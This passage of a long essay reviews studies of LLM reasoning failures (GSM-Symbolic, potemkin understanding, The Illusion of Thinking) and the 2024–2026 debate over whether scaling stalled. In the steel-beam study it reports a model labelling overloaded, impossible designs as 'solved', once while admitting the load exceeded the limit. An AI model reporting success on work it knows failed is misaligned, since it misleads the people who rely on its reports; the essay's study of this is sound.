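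Two 2026 papers disagree about what such remedies achieve. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* attributes the failures to the order of words in training and concludes that models do understand inverse relations. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined the internals of models that had overcome the curse and found signs that they stored the two directions separately. If so, the remedy gave the models a second fact to look up rather than one fact they could use in both directions.

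Nobody seems to have published results from the celebrity test for the leading models of late 2026. The 2026 experiments show that training on facts stated in only one direction still produces the reversal curse. In a commercial model, the curse should mainly affect obscure facts, since the training text probably states well-known facts in both orders.

### Changing the numbers in school mathematics

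GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right, but the questions had been public since 2021 and may have been in the training data. So Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the questions into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. In further versions they added clauses that lengthened the calculation, or an irrelevant clause.

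| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | One irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. With only 100 original questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about four points, so o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points may be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used the study as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument, but agreed that the differences are not significant under their critics' assumptions. The new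 versions also produced somewhat larger numbers, which was another possible explanation for lower scores. The team checked this explanation on two of the models, and both added numbers of up to four digits nearly perfectly.

Adding two clauses to a problem sharply lowered the small models' accuracy, but it also makes the problem harder, and a child would make more mistakes too. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The longer version lowers the price again after 25 minutes and gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, so an hour costs $18.

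The study became famous for its questions with irrelevant clauses. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce the reasoning steps in their training data.

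### Are the irrelevant clauses irrelevant?

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to recreate these questions, which Apple did not release. In March 2026 its author had Claude Opus 4.6 write irrelevant clauses for 945 questions and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. The author then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose added clause a reasonable person might think mattered. On the 117 questions that remained, the three models' accuracy fell by zero to two points, within the margin of error.

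The post concludes that the models sensibly took the mention of small kiwis as a sign that the questioner wanted them left out. That may explain many of the errors but can't explain all of them. In another question from the Apple study, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at current prices. The task is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

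The filtering may also have been too strict. GPT-5.5 threw out a clause saying that an item had been on sale for a different price last month, which most readers would probably ignore. A second model kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, but the loss of accuracy was still too small to distinguish from zero.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests whether irrelevant clauses hurt models through their content or their length by comparing them with neutral filler. When models reasoned step by step, filler containing a number lowered their scores by about five points, roughly half the drop caused by an irrelevant clause. Filler without digits had no measurable effect. The added length therefore did not cause the errors, but models sometimes used the unneeded number.

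### Defining a concept and using it

A few exam questions can show whether a student understands a concept, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same questions are a fair test of an LLM. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that a person answers correctly only if their interpretation is also correct for every other question. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation is correct on the keystone but not elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just facades.

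The team asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to recognise examples, write one under given constraints, and edit one. The models failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks and gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time on the recognition task. The study reports the recognition result as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets guessing at 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that the words did not rhyme.

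These are high error rates for concepts the models could define. It is less certain that the errors show a kind of misunderstanding people never have, because students also recite definitions they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people fail the same tasks.

They also had each model produce an example of a concept and later judge whether the example fit that concept. On a scale from 0 (always consistent) to 1 (no better than chance), GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were far more consistent, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models, so a model's answers can be consistent but wrong.

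No one appears to have repeated this test on the newest models, but an engineering study from October 2026 found a similar gap between getting a fact right and using it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on analysing steel beams, some of them loaded beyond the point of collapse. Claude Opus 5 calculated the collapse load correctly in all ten separate questions about beams and spinning disks. But when given 20 overloaded beams to analyse, it rejected one and reported the other 19 as "solved". In one reply it stated that the load was above the limit and still reported success.

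The task's format was partly to blame, because one label had to cover four requested quantities, three of which still had valid answers. When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 only whether new designs were feasible, it judged every one correctly. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, rejected all 20 of the original impossible beams without prompting.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

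In June 2025, another Apple team published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the most widely discussed of these studies. The team tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be enlarged step by step without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3, and also tested o3-mini.

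The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then:

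M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

In Tower of Hanoi, one disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps the positions of n red and n blue pieces on a line. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

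| Puzzle | Moves needed | Size at which the reasoning models began to collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 pieces of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of tokens left.

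The researchers then put the full solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before.

Marcus welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with a program in 1957, and thought models that failed at it were very unlikely to lead to AGI.

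### Objections to the puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the best-known reply, and it credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen mainly objected that a complete list of moves may not fit in a model's answer, because each move takes about ten tokens in the required format.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
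| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Shojaee and colleagues allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000 tokens, which is enough to write out the answer for 12 disks but not 13. According to replication notes quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, the companies' own limits ranged from 64,000 tokens for R1 to 128,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model could have written out the answer for 15 disks, so a score of zero on that puzzle doesn't measure reasoning. In a revised version of the paper, the Apple team removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

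Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. The original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve these cases. The revised version leaves them out.

Neither correction affects the main results. Lawsen acknowledges that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes up a small fraction of the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites an answer with a note that the remaining moves would be left out to keep it short. Stopping early explains an incomplete list but not an illegal move, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required. The River Crossing failures began with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

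*Give Me a Reason(ing) Model* offers a better explanation of the shorter reasoning. With more than about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped working through the puzzle and instead stated the algorithm, then wrote out the moves without checking each one. A person who wrote out 255 moves this way would probably make mistakes too.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The program only has to state the recursive procedure given above. That procedure works for any number of disks, so it is the kind of general rule that Marcus said his networks lacked. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a model can use such a program without understanding the puzzle, and that standard solutions are probably in its training data. This is a reasonable objection to treating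 the program as a discovery. But the models did have the rule in a usable form, and they failed when they had to carry it out move by move. The experiment with the supplied algorithm also suggests that finding the rule was never their main difficulty.

The same study contains evidence that familiarity mattered too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Their explanation is less convincing for the three-pair version, which closely resembles the old missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Lawsen argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while puzzles with shorter solutions, such as Blocks World, can be much harder.

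Dividing the Tower of Hanoi into stages did not immediately solve the problem. In a follow-up reported by The Decoder, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well this way with up to seven disks but failed with eight or more. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most open models could handle three to five disks but not six, and GPT-5 scored 72% on a varied set of hard algorithmic puzzles. There appear to be no published results on the Apple puzzles for the leading models of late 2026, so the failure at eight disks comes from models that are now more than a year old.

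### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has a more general argument for expecting long answers to fail. An LLM writes one token after another, and each token carries some risk of a mistake from which the answer never recovers. If the risk is e at every step and the steps are independent, the chance that n steps are all correct is:

P = (1 − e)^n

If each move independently has a 1% chance of error, a model will complete 100 moves without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99^100). In the Tower of Hanoi, it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. To have an even chance of completing 15 disks, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 47,000 moves.

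The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that mistakes go unnoticed. If the model checks each step and has a chance c of catching and correcting an error, the remaining risk per step is e × (1 − c). Over 100 steps, this reduction makes a large difference.

| Share of errors corrected | Remaining risk per step | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
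| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

Models can check their work by rereading it, running a program or trying another method, and reinforcement learning can reward them for doing so. An LLM that tests its code and fixes what fails does not need to get every token right the first time. In many tasks, a mistake also does little harm. The Apple team accepted any legal solution to the Tower of Hanoi, so a wasted move did not count as a failure.

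One error can also make later ones more likely, because a model that misses a mistake may build on it. Shojaee and colleagues found that on hard puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on an early wrong answer and devoted the rest of its reasoning to it. Their data also do not fit a constant risk of error per move, under which the first error should come after about the same number of moves with 10 disks as with 12. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

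They also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the failures, by making R1 always choose its most probable token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% when it chose with some randomness, so the failures had a more systematic cause than unlucky token choices.

Errors still compound in current models when nothing reveals them. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a game in which a model asks questions to narrow down a set of article summaries. One wrong answer can ruin the game, and the questioner has no way to tell, so it wastes every later round. The models lost more often as the sets grew. LeCun's formula fits tasks like this well, but it doesn't set a general limit on how long an LLM can work.

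### How people do

Few of these studies tested people, though several rely on assumptions about them. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a schoolchild who really understood mathematics would not be confused by a change of names, but they did not test any. Giving a class the questions about kiwis and school supplies would show which of the extra clauses mislead children.

For the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues point to research showing that people recall sequences less well backwards than forwards. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster from A to Z than from Z to A. But the researchers knew of no case of people learning a fact and completely failing to reverse it, as GPT-3 did.

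Marcus conceded that many people make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers precisely to do such long, tedious jobs correctly. That is a fair standard for a tool, but a model's failure at a task that many people also fail is poor evidence that it lacks understanding.

A comparison with people on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, does count against the models. Shojaee and colleagues noted that people scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models they tested scored lower. The human scores suggest that the 2025 contest was easier, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. The models may have done better on the 2024 contest because they had seen its questions in training.

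### Altered problems in 2026

By 2026 the best models had largely stopped failing when researchers changed only the surface of a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) alters the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at several strengths. The stronger models handled most changes in format and wording. They did much worse when they should have declined to answer, especially if the question rested on an impossible premise. Yang and Wang found the same weakness in how some models handled overloaded beams.

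*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 alterations to AIME problems, such as distorting the syntax or encoding the text visually, while leaving the mathematics unchanged. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost far more, and on some alterations Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems. Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, lost 52%, which the paper calls "a striking anomaly". All the models stayed fairly accurate when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, so the losses came mostly from unusual ways of presenting the text.

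## 2024 to 2026: whether scaling stopped working

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well on altered problems in 2026, are both reasoning models. OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Two months later, news outlets reported that ordinary scaling had begun to produce smaller improvements than expected, and Marcus took the reports as confirmation of his 2022 essay.

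"Diminishing returns" can mean two things here. One is that returns shrink at every step, which happens even if the scaling law described earlier holds exactly. Marcus made the stronger claim that larger models had stopped improving enough to justify their cost or to lead to AGI. Testing that claim requires looking at what the models can do as well as at their loss.

### Disappointing models

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Marcus published a newsletter post whose headline began "CONFIRMED". The following February, he wrote in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*).

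He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". He also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that scaling laws are only empirical observations and deserve some scepticism. He added that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, still made basic mistakes despite having 15 times the computation of Grok 2.

Nadella's speech and Grok 3's mistakes were fairly weak evidence that scaling had diminishing returns. Nadella was describing a debate, and in the same speech he pointed to reasoning as the next thing to scale. Grok 3's mistakes show that it was unreliable, but Marcus would have had to compare it with Grok 2 to show diminishing returns.

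Orion came out at the end of February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a member of the model's team as saying that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. Half a step on that scale is a tenfold increase, since 10 × 10 = 100. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that the model would not do especially well on benchmarks. Reasoning models built on smaller networks beat it at mathematics and coding. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers less than five months later because it was expensive to run.

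After Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that "Scaling has run out". He cited the machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, who had observed that a model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens but without reasoning training, was no better than smaller models with it. The comparison shows that reasoning training was a more efficient way to improve a model, but not that size had stopped helping, because the two kinds of model differed in more than size.

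### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Some customers asked for the old models back, and Altman said the company had "totally screwed up" the release. Marcus told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" but not the quantum leap people had been led to expect.

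Marcus's view had never been so popular with the press. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in the New Yorker that the views of critics like Marcus "seem increasingly moderate". Newport thought that post-training, everything developers do to a model after pretraining, was not strengthening models as much as scaling once had. He compared post-training to souping up a Toyota Camry, which will never turn it into a Ferrari. Marcus quoted this with delight in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* and wrote that it was "safe to say that LLMs won't lead the way" to AGI.

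GPT-5's improvement looked larger or smaller depending on what people compared it with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index.

| Model | Release | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |

GPT-5 scored about three points higher than o3, which was released just under four months earlier, a gain of 0.8 points a month. Over the next seven months, OpenAI's best score rose by about 1.2 points a month. The margins of error are two or three points, so the faster pace could be due to chance, but the scores show no sign of a plateau after GPT-5. Many users, though, had expected GPT-5 to bring a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

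### What the loss figures showed later

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own private code, which the models had not seen in training. It reported the figures as log-perplexities, another name for the loss defined earlier (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Code is easier to predict than ordinary text, so the losses are lower than Chinchilla's. The losses below come from overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts them into geometric averages of the probabilities.

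| | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

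The 2024 reports had some basis. OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced for years, and GPT-5 was evidently not the product of the enormous pretraining run that readers might have expected from its number. This could mean either that pretraining had reached a limit or that OpenAI had stopped scaling it up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the second explanation. Companies had trouble getting enough chips to work together on a single run, and reasoning training offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

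GPT-4.5 was a larger model and predicted code better, which suggests that the scaling law still held. But the improvement was not worth what it cost customers at the time, and this supports part of Marcus's case.

### Two more things to scale

Reinforcement learning gave developers a different way to use computation. They give a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out intermediate steps. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write a worked solution, so developers can scale this training by adding problems, attempts and rounds.

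Developers can also increase the computation spent on each answer, often called test-time compute. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and take a majority vote. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the attempts are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer. A majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will be right 85% of the time. If each attempt had only a 40% chance, voting would make the result worse, so scaling by voting amplifies an ability the model already has.

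OpenAI published results for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's puzzles, published results for an early version of o3 run at two levels of computation.

| Test | Model and effort | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| AIME | o1, one attempt | 74% |
| AIME | o1, most common answer in 64 attempts | 83% |
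| AIME | o1, best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a trained scoring function | 93% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, lower setting | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, about 172 times as much computation | 87.5% |

Most of the gain over GPT-4o on AIME came from a single attempt by o1, before any voting. That gain combines the effects of reasoning training and the longer answers it produces. Taking a vote among 64 attempts, rather than using one, raised o1's score by another nine points. On ARC, o3 gained almost twelve points from 172 times as much computation. Both gains are about five points for each tenfold increase, so returns diminish much as they do in pretraining. o3 also had an advantage on ARC because OpenAI had trained it on some of the benchmark's public puzzles.

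OpenAI's loss figures help separate the effect of pretraining from other causes of improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. The gain is about seven times the gap between o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index, if the two sets of scores use the same scale.

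In his Fortune article, Marcus accepted that extra thinking time would help for a while on some problems. He doubted that it would generalise, because companies were demonstrating it in mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of checked training data. Answers about business decisions or friendships are harder to check. He also noted that reasoning models still hallucinated and cost more to run. His point about checking is still a serious one. If it is right, progress should be faster in fields with automatic checks than in others.

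### Who claimed that scale was enough?

Critics say that pure scaling failed, since companies had to find a new method. Defenders reply that nobody sensible had promised one training method would do everything. Who is right depends partly on what scaling's advocates had claimed.

The clearest example in Marcus's article is a May 2022 post by Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus cut the quotation off at "etc". De Freitas went on to list smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of data, such as images) and innovative data among the problems left to solve, and called for research on them. He thought these were all problems of scaling and that debates about symbols were a waste of time. That claim is bold, and Marcus was entitled to attack it, but it doesn't rule out new methods.

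Marcus's other examples are less direct. He mentions T-shirts with the slogan "scale is all you need". He also quotes Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Marcus says this "seemed to flow from the same premise", though Musk did not say how it would happen. His Stanford example is an outside group's summary of what OpenAI and Anthropic believed. The university's language-processing group described the companies' 2023 strategy as "simply scaling up model size, data, compute, and dollars spent".

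Researchers at those companies had often attributed progress to more than scaling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributed it to better algorithms, data and computation. Hernandez and Brown both worked at OpenAI, and Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper published the same month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He counted gains in computation separately from gains from algorithms and from what he called "unhobbling", which included teaching models to reason step by step. Even Scott Alexander, in his exchange with Marcus, had given only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without a paradigm shift.

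In February 2025 Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By then OpenAI was selling reasoning models, which use extra computation when they run, so he may have widened the claim to fit them. Believers in scaling can keep widening it, but if "scaling" means spending more on whatever method currently works, no result could refute the claim.

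The slogan still influenced investors and journalists, who heard that bigger models would lead to AGI, and company leaders did little to correct them. Many people held the view Marcus was attacking, although the researchers closest to the work usually held a more careful version.

### Are reasoning models still a kind of scaling?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest case for scaling in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the industry's many techniques are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this view, reinforcement learning works because pretraining has already given the model something to reinforce. If no attempt at a problem ever succeeds, training has no successful steps to make more probable.

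Raschka similarly thinks that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that pretraining may contribute more than knowledge, since models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracked improvements in pretraining.

GPT-4o and o3 show the limits of this argument. They had about the same loss, but o3 could do far more, so low loss alone was not enough to produce o3's abilities. Kaplan (2026) makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is an incomplete measure of a finished model.

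Reinforcement learning was not new either, since OpenAI had already used it to train GPT-3 on human feedback. Developers now used it on a much larger scale and rewarded correct answers to hard problems. That counts as a new kind of method under the definition of pure scaling used here, because it trains the network to do something other than predict the next token. But it is a much smaller change than the one Marcus recommended. The networks are still transformers, and developers did not have to build explicit rules about objects or time into them. Marcus can fairly point out that the programs that check answers during training are symbolic, but they do none of the model's reasoning.

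### Computation and algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

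Researchers often describe the combined effect as effective computation:

effective computation = C × A

- C is the number of operations used to train the model.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability since some starting date.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, and used it to estimate that algorithmic efficiency (A) was growing about sixfold a year. At that rate, A grows 216 times in three years. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a model trained on just under 10^26 used up to five times as much computation. Multiplying 216 by five gives an increase in effective computation of about 1,080 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about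 three-quarters of that increase. This is only a rough illustration, because it compares models from two companies and assumes that the sixfold rate continued.

Other estimates are much lower. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had fallen 44-fold by 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training procedures made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these gains are also about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year over six years.

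Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods. They also used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the Claude figure, and some improvements have little effect at that scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of the network for each token might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient. The larger gain could be credited to either the algorithm or the computation, since it needs both.

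Patel and Han think that the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible at all, by stopping the training from breaking down as networks grew. Computation also produces algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to:

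(labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Doubling the researchers' labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, while doubling both labour and computation doubles the pace. This helps explain why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the recent gains and still call computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Scaling alone was therefore not enough to produce the models of 2026, and the critics who predicted this have a good claim to have been right. But the evidence shows how companies made progress, and does not settle whether more scaling alone could have produced similar models. No company has published results from training a model like GPT-4 with a hundred or a thousand times the computation and no reasoning training. Companies had cheaper ways to improve their models, though these methods still relied on large pretrained networks.

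### Did progress stall?

Overall progress did not stall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. The reports of a wall appeared several months later. Newport's suggestion that post-training improved models less than scaling had does not fit this record, although benchmarks probably overrepresent subjects where answers are easy to check.

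Pretraining progress also recovered. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

That figure probably makes the change look more dramatic than it was. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computation available. If so, much of the steep rise is catching up and may not continue. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its set of private code is small. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which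 would show how much of the improvement came from using more computation. None of these doubts suggests that pretraining was still stalled.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this finding. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts end with an unreleased model from November 2026, which has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher capability score than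 Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because the company would also have increased its research computation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that both companies may have sped up because of large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and each company sped up once. If this explanation is right, the faster pace has lasted at both companies, but there is less reason to expect further acceleration.

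In April 2025, Marcus claimed that scaling had run out. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations, and he inferred that the whole approach was near its limit. He was right only about a pause in one company's pretraining. His forecast of progress was wrong because developers had other things to scale besides pretraining, and the pause ended.

Progress could still stall later. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than three times as much to efficiency as better models, and developers cannot collect another internet's worth of text. Developers can have models write new training text, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works. If it works badly, they expect pretraining progress to slow, though they say they have no active reason to think that it will.

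## 2026: what mathematical proofs and working agents show

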